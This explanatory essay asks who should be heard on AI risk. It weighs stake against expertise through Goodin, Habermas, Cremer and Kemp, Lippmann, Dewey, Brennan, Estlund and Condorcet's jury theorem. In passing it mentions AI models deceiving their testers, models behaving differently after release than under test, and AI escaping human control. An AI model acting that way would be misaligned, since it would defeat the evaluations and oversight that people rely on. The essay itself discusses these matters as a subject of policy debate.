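# Who Should Be Heard on AI Risk: Stake, Expertise and the Judging of Qualifications

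## What does it mean to be heard on AI risk, and on what grounds?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The term covers harms already under way, such as fraud with cloned voices, and harms that may never happen, up to human extinction. People disagree about who should be heard on these risks. Some say everyone whose life is at stake should be, while others say people earn a hearing by knowing the subject. That knowledge is hard to judge because the field changes within months and has no agreed body of experts.

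In a hypothetical parliamentary inquiry into advanced AI, two hundred people have applied for five witness seats. One is an AI researcher who won a famous prize for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Another is a self-taught safety researcher with no degree, who has spent four years finding cases of AI models deceiving their testers and publishes the results on a blog. A virologist fears that AI will help someone make a pathogen. A former employee of a leading AI company wants to describe what she saw there before she resigned. Another applicant is a bus driver whose name was drawn in a lottery of the electoral roll.

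The committee needs a reason for each seat, even if seating these five would look fair, because every one of them has rivals. Other prize-winners think the danger is hype, other employees left the same company with no complaints, and the lottery could have picked any of several million people. A good reason for seating the virologist may not apply to the bus driver.

### Four senses of being heard

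Who should be heard on AI risk is a hard question partly because "being heard" can mean four things: permission to speak, attention, credence (being believed) and decision power (a share in the choice).

Of permission, attention and credence, permission is the easiest to grant. According to the UK Parliament's public guide, *Give evidence to a select committee*, a committee will often publish an open call for written evidence, but it decides whom to invite to answer questions in person. Under those rules, all two hundred applicants have permission to speak, since each can submit a document, but only five get the committee's attention for an afternoon. Attention is scarcer than permission, and it comes before credence, because even a highly credible person can't persuade people who aren't listening.

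Credence is a separate matter. The former employee may hold the committee's attention for an hour and still leave half the members doubting her. The safety researcher could win credence by running the experiment in front of the committee, so that members see the model deceive its tester. They would then not need deference, which means adopting another person's judgement because of who that person is, without checking the reasons. For most technical claims, no such demonstration is available, and a committee has to defer to somebody.

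The witnesses have no decision power beyond their votes in elections. The committee itself has little, because a British select committee's recommendations do not bind the government.

A reason to hear someone in one sense may not be a reason to hear them in another. The bus driver has a stake, meaning something to gain or lose from how AI develops. That is a good reason to let him speak, and perhaps to give him a share in the decision, but not to believe him about whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would produce a working virus. The virologist is the person to believe about that, though her knowledge of viruses does not obviously entitle her to a larger say than his in how much danger a country should accept. The prize explains why journalists would come to hear the AI researcher, but it may or may not make the researcher's forecasts more reliable. People may need neither a stake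 nor knowledge to be allowed to speak, since many would defend that permission even for someone who has neither.

People have long confused being heard with having power, in fields other than AI. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked the ways American officials involved residents in public programmes. She placed informing and consulting among the rungs of "tokenism", where citizens may "hear and be heard" but cannot make the powerful act on what they say. One rung higher, citizens may advise, but officials keep the right to decide. A similar complaint now recurs in work on AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared formal public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and found that policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns. How serious a failing this is depends on what a consultation is for. An engineer who advises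 on the strength of a bridge does not expect a vote on whether to build it, but residents whose houses stand in its way might well expect one.

The invented committee closely resembles a real one, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the programme for a hearing on 13 October, lists eleven witnesses. Four researchers and former company staff came first, then one representative each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, then three officials. None appeared as an ordinary member of the public. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, and immediately put that evidence to the companies. Five weeks later, the committee's report *Guardrails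 for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in British regulation, including whistleblower protection and the lack of a legal power to examine companies' models. The government would still decide what to do, however much the witnesses had been believed.

### Two models of discourse

The disagreement over seats reflects two views of how a discussion should run. In the democratic model, having a stake justifies taking part. When a town votes on closing its high street to cars, the florist and the traffic engineer get one vote each, and nobody thinks this insults the engineer. The vote is meant only partly to find a good traffic plan. It also gives the result what political theorists call legitimacy, meaning that the losers have a reason to accept it even though they disagree with it.

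In the expert model, people are entitled to take part because they are qualified. When a patient has chest pains, a brother-in-law's love for the patient doesn't qualify him to read the heart trace, so only the cardiologist's reading counts. But this expertise gives the cardiologist credence, not decision power. The cardiologist may be the only person worth believing about the blocked artery, but the patient decides whether to have the operation.

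Both models are at least as old as Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates describes the Athenian assembly using each of them. When the Athenians debate a building they send for builders, and when they debate ships they send for shipwrights. If a man without the skill offers advice, they laugh at him, however rich or noble he is, until he gives up or the constables drag him out. But on affairs of state anyone may speak, including cobblers and sailors, and nobody asks who taught them. Protagoras, the teacher Socrates is questioning, explains the difference with a myth. Zeus sends justice and reverence to humankind, and Hermes asks whether to distribute them like medicine, where one skilled person serves many, or to give everyone a share. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have them.

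In Protagoras's myth, the cobbler may speak because he knows something about justice, as every citizen must. His right therefore rests on a qualification, though one that all citizens share. The argument from stake would let him speak even if he knew nothing, because the city's decisions will affect him. Philosophers have developed this idea into the "all-affected principle". Both arguments support hearing the cobbler, but they can lead to different conclusions about other people, such as foreigners, whom a city's decisions may affect although they have no share in its civic life.

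In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002) argue that a society risks paralysis if it refers technical decisions to the widest democratic process, and invites popular opposition if it relies on the best expert advice. They respond by separating the right to contribute to the technical part of a decision, which comes from expertise, from the right to a say in the political part, which comes from having a stake. Scientists hold both rights, but their technical right covers only their own specialism. Outside it, Collins and Evans treat scientists as no different from other citizens. On their scheme, a prize-winning AI researcher speaks as an expert about neural networks but as an ordinary citizen about how viruses are made.

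AI risk resembles the town vote because the possible harms reach people who never chose to use the technology, and because how much danger to accept for how much benefit is not a technical question. It resembles the consultation because some of the disputed points are purely technical. An amateur cannot settle by reflection, for example, whether a model that behaves well under test will behave well after release. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition launched in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, combines the vote and the consultation in its demands. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, to be lifted only after "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The headline of the institute's press release,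 *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, shows that the signatories have very different claims to a hearing, but the petition's running count gives every signature the same weight.

Neither comparison fits AI risk perfectly. A resident can learn a good deal about traffic by standing at the kerb, and a patient can check that the cardiologist has a licence, but the public cannot easily observe AI risk, and no licence exists for experts on it. Collins and Evans describe a further problem of timing, the "expert's regress": it becomes clear who the real experts were in a scientific controversy only after it has ended, but politicians have to pick their advisers sooner because politics moves faster than scientific agreement.

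The technical and political parts are also harder to separate than the scheme suggests. If the committee defines its subject as the loss of human control over AI, the safety researcher becomes a central witness and the virologist a marginal one, but the reverse is true if it defines its subject as terrorism. Somebody has to choose which harms matter most before anyone can say who the experts are, and that choice looks more like the town vote than the consultation.

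### Qualification, expertise and credential

A qualification here means whatever makes a person more likely than others to be right about a given question, not a diploma. Expertise, meaning skill and knowledge built up through study or practice, is the most common source of qualification but not the only one. The former employee may have no special skill in judging AI systems, but she is qualified to say what her managers did with a warning because she was in the room. Since qualification depends on the question, a person can be highly qualified on one topic and not at all on another.

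A credential, such as a degree, a post, a prize or a list of publications, is a visible sign of qualification, but a person can have either one without the other. Collins and Evans use the term "experience-based experts" for people who have specialist ability but no certificate for it. They insist that such people are simply experts, and that they are found in small groups rather than throughout the population. The self-taught safety researcher could be one, but four years of work do not prove it, because a person can be wrong for that long.

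Anyone who assembles a panel has to judge expertise by indirect signs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey that questions a panel in repeated rounds and lets its members revise their answers. Of its 272 experts, 269 had at least two years of work on AI risk, 231 had produced at least three substantive works, and 228 met both tests. These figures imply that either test was enough for entry. By that standard, the safety researcher in the invented case would qualify on years alone. The prize-winner would be excluded if the celebrated work was all on improving the performance of neural networks, and so would the virologist if she took up the subject last spring. Different signs would have produced a different panel, which is one reason people dispute who counts as an expert on AI risk.

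Credentialism is the mistake of treating credentials as the qualification itself and so dismissing people who lack them without hearing them. (Sociologists also use the word for employers' growing demand for degrees.) A clerk with two hundred applications and one afternoon can look first at degrees and positions held without making this mistake. The clerk makes it by opening an applicant's blog, finding a careful, repeatable experiment, and rejecting it because its author never went to university.

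### The groups in the dispute

Six groups do most of the arguing about AI risk, or have others argue for them. AI researchers build or study AI systems, whether or not they work on the dangers. AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from those systems, especially the most advanced. Critics of present harms study what AI already does to people, such as discrimination in policing and hiring, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The companies that develop leading systems know things about their own models that outsiders can't, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the public believes. Domain experts, like the virologist, specialize in a field through which AI might do harm. The public is everyone else, and so includes nearly everyone with a stake.

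These groups overlap. Some safety researchers work at AI companies, and any current or former employee of one is also an insider. Commentators also divide the field differently. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) divided it into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", the last being people who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. They openly sided with the reformers, and their labels favor that side. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) disputed the popular picture of two hostile camps, one worried about present harms and the other about future catastrophe. They argued that the camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. The popular picture had become more entrenched in March 2023, when an open letter with over 30,000 signatories called for a six-month pause in training the most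 powerful models and other researchers attacked it for neglecting harms already happening.

They also list each camp's complaints about the other, many of which concern being heard. Critics of present harms say that they struggled to get attention and funding for their warnings, that safety researchers disregard their expertise, and that some of them lost their careers for speaking up. They also object that the other camp has been better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Safety researchers say that these critics answer them with words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that they have been punished socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith.

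## Why would having a stake entitle someone to be heard?

The bus driver in the invented inquiry has no special knowledge of AI, so any claim he has to a seat is an entitlement, meaning a claim based on having a stake or on equal citizenship. Philosophers have defended such claims on different grounds, and someone can accept one defence while rejecting the others.

### The all-affected principle

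According to an old maxim of Roman law, what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. The political philosopher Robert Goodin developed a modern version of this idea in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that a democracy can't decide by vote who its voters are, because that vote would already need an electorate. Most states settle the matter by territory or shared history. Goodin thought these tests were reasonable only because people who live close together, or share a past, tend to affect one another's interests. If that is why they are reasonable, the electorate should consist of everyone whose interests a decision affects.

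He considered the rule that people should have a say in the laws that bind them, and found it too narrow. A country's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it affects foreign fishermen too.

Deciding who counts as affected is harder. The rule is circular if it includes only the people whom the decision actually affects, because that depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He extended this to outcomes under any possible agenda, since someone also has to choose which questions come to a vote. The resulting ideal is to give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin did not expect this to happen. As a second best, he suggested a body of international law under which outsiders could claim compensation for harm.

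In a later paper, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin proposes tiers of government. Local voters would decide local matters, and a higher tier, in which foreigners also vote, would decide matters that cross borders. AI would belong in the higher tier, since a company in California can release a model to most of the world in an afternoon. *The All-Affected Principle*, an introduction to recent work on that principle, opens with a similar case from a novel, in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the sky from Texas.

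But being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them gets a say in it. Goodin accepted limits of this kind to protect private life. Other critics reject the principle altogether. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five reasons why being affected might create a right to take part, including protecting people's interests and treating them fairly, and concludes that all five fail.

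Nozick's example is a weaker objection when the subject is AI risk. The rejected suitors never had a right to marry the woman, but a person who dies in an epidemic that someone made with AI's help had a right to her life, and an argument for hearing her can start from that right.

### Justification and consent

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), is that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Modern societies, he argued, no longer share a religion or tradition that could settle which rules are right, so they have to rely on argument. A discussion can justify a rule to everyone only if anyone may join in, raise any objection and speak without fear. People who shut someone out can't know what objection that person would have raised.

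Habermas's test is whether everyone affected could agree to a rule, but he wanted the discussion to actually take place. He thought people are poor judges of what others need, so a few thoughtful people could not replace that discussion by imagining everyone else's objections and answering them. Real discussions of AI do not end in agreement, though, and at some point a legislature has to vote. Habermas allowed for this by treating a majority decision as a pause in an argument that the losers may reopen. That works less well for a decision nobody can reverse, and many AI safety researchers think building a system more capable than any human would be such a decision.

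Another argument is that people have a right not to have their lives put at serious risk without good reason. Building an AI system that might kill them puts their lives at risk, so its builders must either ask for their consent or give them a justification they could accept. A similar rule lets the cardiologist's patient refuse the operation. The writer Andy Masley is otherwise wary of calls to make AI more democratic, but is very worried about AI imposing huge risks "that citizens never signed up for" (*What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*).

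Taken literally, a requirement of consent would forbid too much. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, so if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right gives way if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since pedestrians also need ambulances and deliveries.

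Whether AI passes this test depends on who gets the benefits and how large the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion will see little need for consent, while someone who puts it at one in ten will think the companies are doing something outrageous. The argument for hearing everyone therefore relies on an estimate that most people cannot make for themselves.

### What specialists overlook

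In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Researchers had already paused some experiments voluntarily. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of them, with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. The next year the American government based its guidelines on their recommendations. Scientists still cite the meeting as a model of responsible self-regulation, and people who want AI researchers to regulate themselves often mention it.

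The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA limited it to laboratory safety, leaving out what the resulting medicines would cost and who could get them. One of the first was human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982, and the price of insulin later became a bitter political issue in the United States. A person with diabetes at the meeting would have had an obvious reason to ask about price, although nobody can know whether they would have thought to in 1975.

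People argue from such cases that specialists with similar training and lives tend to overlook the same things, and that those who will live with a technology notice some of them. Asilomar supports this only in part. The biologists left out a topic, but their judgement of the danger has held up well, and decades of experiments under steadily looser rules have not caused the epidemics some people feared. Patients might have improved the list of questions, but not necessarily the answers about bacteria.

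### Whose values define existential risk?

The best-known attempt to apply arguments like these to the study of human extinction is *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), written by two researchers in the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, technologically enhanced beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

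Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs are built into the field's central term. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced it, defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". Someone has to decide what is desirable, and Bostrom chose technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Under that definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange.

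A later definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord, refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord would leave the question of what that potential is to a "Long Reflection", a patient worldwide discussion held once the main dangers are under control. Cremer and Kemp (2024) reply that nobody can tell which dangers threaten our potential without first deciding what it is.

Cremer and Kemp think few people share the underlying values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the broad family to which utilitarians belong. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires funded much of it. They say that none of this shows the values are wrong, but that relying on one unusual set of values is reckless when nobody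 is certain which values are right and the researchers are advising governments.

The values also affect the advice. Ord ranked AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but he recommended research into safe advanced AI over delaying or stopping its development. That makes sense to someone who thinks a future without advanced technology would itself be a catastrophe, but someone who only wants humanity to survive might well prefer to stop development. Bostrom has discussed constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions, and Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify such measures.

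They want scholars to study what could cause extinction separately from why extinction would be bad and what kind of future would be good, and to state their moral assumptions openly. They also want the field to borrow methods from disaster research, which looks at how vulnerable a society is as well as what might strike it, and to recruit people with more varied values and backgrounds. They argue that the field's policy recommendations should then go to deliberative assemblies and await the approval of ordinary citizens, since citizens "will be the ones who will bear this risk".

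Cremer and Kemp defend this last step partly on grounds of accuracy. They cite Hong and Page's finding that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually better. They also expect voters to restrain risk-taking, because people rarely agree to gamble their own lives for a distant utopia.

### The replies

Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has paid for much of the research on AI safety. She wrote in her post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed the criticism, and some offered to pay for more.

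Other commenters criticized the argument. One objected that majorities have been terrible moral guides. A few centuries ago, most people held views about women, animals and other races that now seem abhorrent, and reformers such as the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay and the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were in small minorities. A defender of the paper agreed that being in a minority is no sign of error, but suggested that a small group should still ask how similar groups had gone wrong. Another pointed out that Bentham had argued against his own privileges, whereas the views under attack suited the rich people who funded them. The first commenter disagreed, arguing that preparing for pandemics, one of the field's main projects, would greatly help poor countries.

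The history of moral minorities is a good reason to protect unpopular speakers, but a weaker reason to let them act without anyone else's agreement. Lay had to persuade other Quakers to give up slaveholding because he could not order them to. Cremer and Kemp did not ask anyone to silence longtermists.

The objection about money is harder to answer, and it came from a commenter who had defended the paper on other points. If funding needed broad agreement, donors could no longer back long shots in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly. They also could never find neglected causes, because a cause that most people already support is not neglected. AI safety was itself neglected for years. Another commenter expected a worldwide assembly to cut spending on reducing the risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. A reader replied that such cuts would be a failure only if present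 spending is right, which was the point in dispute.

This objection applies more to research grants than to policy. A donor who pays for an eccentric study usually puts nobody else in danger, so the case for asking everyone's consent is weak. That case is much stronger when a government responds to the study by monitoring its citizens, or when a company uses it to justify building the system that the study describes as dangerous.

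One commenter called the paper poorly argued because it tried to cover too much, and complained that it never mentioned how hard it would be to include future generations in a democracy.

### A right to AI

Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to judge recommendations about catastrophe. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *Position: The Right to AI*, that people should also help run ordinary AI systems. They argue that AI has become infrastructure, like roads or schools, and that everyone it affects should have a right to help govern it. They model this right on the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's claim that residents, and not only planners, should shape the places where they live.

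Some supporters of the public's right to be heard on AI give four grounds for it. First, decisions that affect the public need its input to be legitimate. Second, systems trained on large datasets can misrepresent minorities, so minorities should help to design them. Third, if a few companies control what people read and learn, people lose some of their ability to form their own views. Fourth, the public produced the data that the companies train their models on. This last ground does not depend on harm. A novelist whose books helped to train a chatbot could claim a say as a contributor even if the chatbot never harmed her.

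Mushkani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder of participation into four tiers:

- **Consumer-based.** People use AI products and may fill in a feedback form.
- **Private organization-led.** Companies take in some public feedback but keep control of the models and the training data.
- **Government-controlled.** The state sets binding rules and may hold consultations, though it can overlook local knowledge.
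- **Citizen-controlled.** Communities own data jointly, and assemblies of citizens oversee how AI is used and audited.

Specialists have a role even in the top tier. In medicine or aviation, the community would set the aims and values, and experts would guide the technical details.

The paper offers nine projects as evidence. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm sent more donations than human organizers had to poorer areas with less access to food. This is a success for people who knew the problem at first hand, and better evidence than Asilomar that such people can improve the answers as well as the questions. But the participants could see where the donations went and judge the result, and nobody can do that for a system that might escape human control. Mushkani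 and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which organizers invite people in and then ignore them.

### When everyone has a stake

If AI could kill everyone, everyone has a stake, and stake no longer helps us choose between people. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her. For present harms, this would give an actor whose voice a company has cloned more weight than a retired teacher who never uses the internet. For extinction, the two would get almost equal weight, since both would lose their lives. A child would lose more years than a pensioner, but favouring children would still leave some two billion people to choose from. The inquiry's clerk, with two hundred applicants for five seats, would have to draw lots.

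Goodin prefers equal votes anyway, because people asked to state their own stakes would exaggerate. He thinks equal votes are fair when a body decides so many different matters that each person's large and small stakes roughly balance out. A parliament meets that condition, but a council that dealt only with AI might not, because workers whose jobs AI threatens would have more at stake than others in many of its decisions.

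Some of the people with the most to lose cannot take part at all. Foreigners could vote if states let them, though few states do in national elections. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) calls people not yet born "ontologically disenfranchised". Parents can speak for their children, but concern fades over the generations. If everyone has two children, each of us will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin's text has 256, the figure for the eighth), and nobody can feel much for that many strangers. Goodin instead proposes legal duties to the future, perhaps enforced by a commissioner, and holds that a majority that ignores them acts undemocratically.

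In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people several generations away. If he is right, leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. Extinction complicates both positions because future people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

Majorities are a danger too. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything built there. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but the town will probably vote against it. He calls this homogenizing democracy, in which the majority's values become everyone's. He prefers pluralist democracy, in which people with very different beliefs share control of the government but can't force one way of life on each other. He sees homogenizing democracy at work when opponents of data centres say that nobody wants them, though about a quarter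 of Americans use chatbots every day. He argues that if half the public hates a product and a quarter likes it, the half that hates it has no right to ban it.

Masley does think, however, that people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and over AI that would make terrible weapons easy to get. On this view, a majority may restrict something because it endangers them, but not merely because they dislike it. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because the same model can write sermons and help make a pathogen, and specialists disagree about how much it helps with the pathogen.

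He also recounts Google's attempt to consult more people. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of its AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer that he and his colleagues had spent two years assembling an outside ethics board of nine members. Campaigners objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, over her remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members stepped down, then she did, and the board ended within a week. Hearing everyone with a stake means hearing people one finds offensive, which many supporters of the idea will not accept in practice. Masley himself sees no reason to ask the Taliban what values a chatbot should have, though he says he would reconsider if AI came to run all of society.

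### What each argument supports

Goodin's argument is about votes, so it supports decision power. On AI, that most plausibly means a share in choosing the governments that regulate the companies, and perhaps some say for foreigners. The argument doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the bus driver's forecasts. The discourse principle supports giving everyone permission to speak, and also attention, since raising an objection achieves nothing if nobody answers it. It doesn't support deference to anyone, because only reasons count in the kind of discussion Habermas describes.

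If the argument from danger requires the consent of the people at risk, it gives them power over the decision, and in the extreme case it gives each of them a veto. Hansson's more workable version gives them less. They can insist on a fair system and on an explanation of how it benefits them, so they have a claim to attention from whoever is creating the danger. They share in the decision only if fairness requires it, as it probably does when the danger is death.

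The argument that people with a stake notice what specialists overlook gives a reason to pay attention to them and, unlike the other arguments, to give what they say some credence. But it relies on their knowing something, so it is an argument from qualification and applies only to what they know about. A woman whom a welfare agency's algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud should be believed about what the mistake did to her, but she learned nothing from it about whether AI will help someone build a biological weapon.

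## Why would knowledge earn a greater say, and on which questions?

Nobody can check more than a small part of what they rely on. The safety researcher in the invented inquiry can show that a model deceives its testers, but has to ask someone like the virologist whether the model's laboratory advice is any good. The virologist can't read the model's code. People learn one subject well and trust others for the rest, which philosophers call the division of intellectual labour. As a result, the members of a society together know far more than any one of them does.

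This only works if people who know a subject get more credence on it than people who don't. Whether they should also have more power over decisions is harder to settle.

### Lippmann and Dewey

In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) argued that democratic theory requires something impossible, that citizens have an opinion worth expressing on every public question. He had never met anyone who could do this, including presidents and professors of political science, and he couldn't do it himself, though he followed public affairs for a living. He had read a five-hundred-page civics textbook, which covered topics from city sewers to Indian opium, and found no explanation of how someone with a job and children could keep up. He didn't expect more schooling to help, because public problems change faster than teachers can grasp them. AI is an extreme case, since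 a lesson on what chatbots can't do may be out of date before the course ends.

Lippmann distinguished insiders, by which he meant anyone placed to understand a matter and act on it, from outsiders. He did not think that experts were better people who deserved to rule. Competence belongs to a particular job, he wrote, which is why excellent car manufacturers and scientists often talk nonsense about politics. Outsiders, he argued, can't judge the merits of a question, but they can judge whether the people in charge are following a settled rule or doing as they please. On AI, the public could then judge whether a company had kept to its own published safety policy, but not whether the policy was any good. Where outsiders have no such test, Lippmann advised them to keep an open mind and wait, which is poor advice if the harm can't be undone.

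The philosopher John Dewey defended democratic participation against sceptics such as Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*. He agreed that research is a job for specialists, but denied that it qualifies them to govern. He compared experts to shoemakers, who know best how to mend a shoe but need the wearer to tell them where it pinches. He thought that experts who stop listening to the public lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, and become a class with interests of its own. In his view, citizens don't have to do the research themselves, as long as they can judge what its results mean for their common concerns. He added that nobody could tell how well citizens would judge until they had the facts instead of secrecy and propaganda.

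The shoe comparison fits harms already under way better than a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can describe such a catastrophe from experience. Dewey's remark about secrecy applies to both, because AI companies keep much of what they know about their models to themselves.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Its best-known living defender is the political philosopher Jason Brennan, whose paper *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) begins with a criminal trial. Suppose the jurors ignore the evidence, or convict the defendant because of a conspiracy theory or because he is a Muslim. The state would wrong him by enforcing that verdict, even if he were guilty. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or greatly alter their prospects, through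 a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. He calls this the competence principle. He thinks it applies to elections too, because the stakes are high and the losers can't walk away, so he would give the vote only to citizens who can show some competence. He points out that every democracy already excludes children on this ground.

Brennan (2016) wrote in *Epistocracy at Aeon* that epistocracy, like democracy, spreads power among the many rather than a small elite, but tries to stop the ignorant from drowning out the informed. He concedes that some reasonable people will object to any way of sorting voters. This makes epistocracy unjust too, he says, though less unjust than letting everyone vote.

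Under the competence principle, it would be wrong for a parliament to pass an AI law without understanding it. But the principle is only a reason to exclude people, so the committee can't use it to decide whether to prefer the virologist or the AI researcher.

The philosopher David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do. *Estlund on Epistocracy* notes that many other democrats deny this, or deny that political questions have true answers at all. But Estlund denies that knowing more entitles someone to rule. He called that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought voters were systematically wrong about economics. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, Catholics would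 be entitled to rule everyone else provided that Catholicism was true, and the argument is no better when made for economists.

Estlund thinks that expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including those who are reasonable but mistaken. He doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test. A citizen can reasonably worry that educated people share a blind spot nobody has identified, even if they don't. Estlund does believe that bosses can be legitimate, but he explains in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" isn't a good answer to the question of what makes someone boss.

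Brennan asks much the same question about democracy, where each voter holds a small share of power over all the others. He asks who gave that share to someone who knows nothing. Estlund's best answer is that equal votes avoid the need to rank anyone. That is persuasive for elections, but less so for narrow questions, where most people accept rankings without complaint. For example, few would call it an insult to have a virologist rather than a bus driver check a laboratory's virus samples.

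*Authority and Expertise* gives a different reason for resisting epistocracy. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for my own unreliability, so the paper holds that this authority is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't leave me with a very similar problem. Someone who can't tell whether a powerful AI would escape human control may be just as bad at judging which forecaster to obey.

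### The mathematics of votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that people now use to defend democracy. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If *p* is below one half, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

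Real voters differ in how often they are right. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, imagines a patient choosing between two treatments, one of which will save his life. He consults four interns, who are each right 60% of the time, and a specialist who is right 75% of the time. If he goes with the majority, his chance of survival is 73.4%, which is lower than if he followed the specialist alone. His best policy is to count the interns' opinions for less than hers, following the specialist unless all four interns disagree with her, which raises his chance to 76.3%.

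When two answers are equally likely and voters are independent, the general rule, published by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, is to give each voter a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Suppose the committee starts with even odds that a model is dangerous. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that it is. She is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds of danger rise to 4 to 1. Then a witness who is right 55% of the time says the model is safe, which divides those odds by 55/45, or about 1.22. Multiplying and dividing odds is the same as adding and subtracting their logarithms, so the committee can add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

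| How often the voter is right | Weight | Equivalent number of 55% voters |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 7 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 15 |

A voter who is right 80% of the time therefore counts for about seven who are right 55% of the time. A panel of seven such people is still less reliable than she is, because they balance her vote only when all seven vote against her, and they would usually disagree among themselves. A majority vote would need about seventy of them to match her accuracy.

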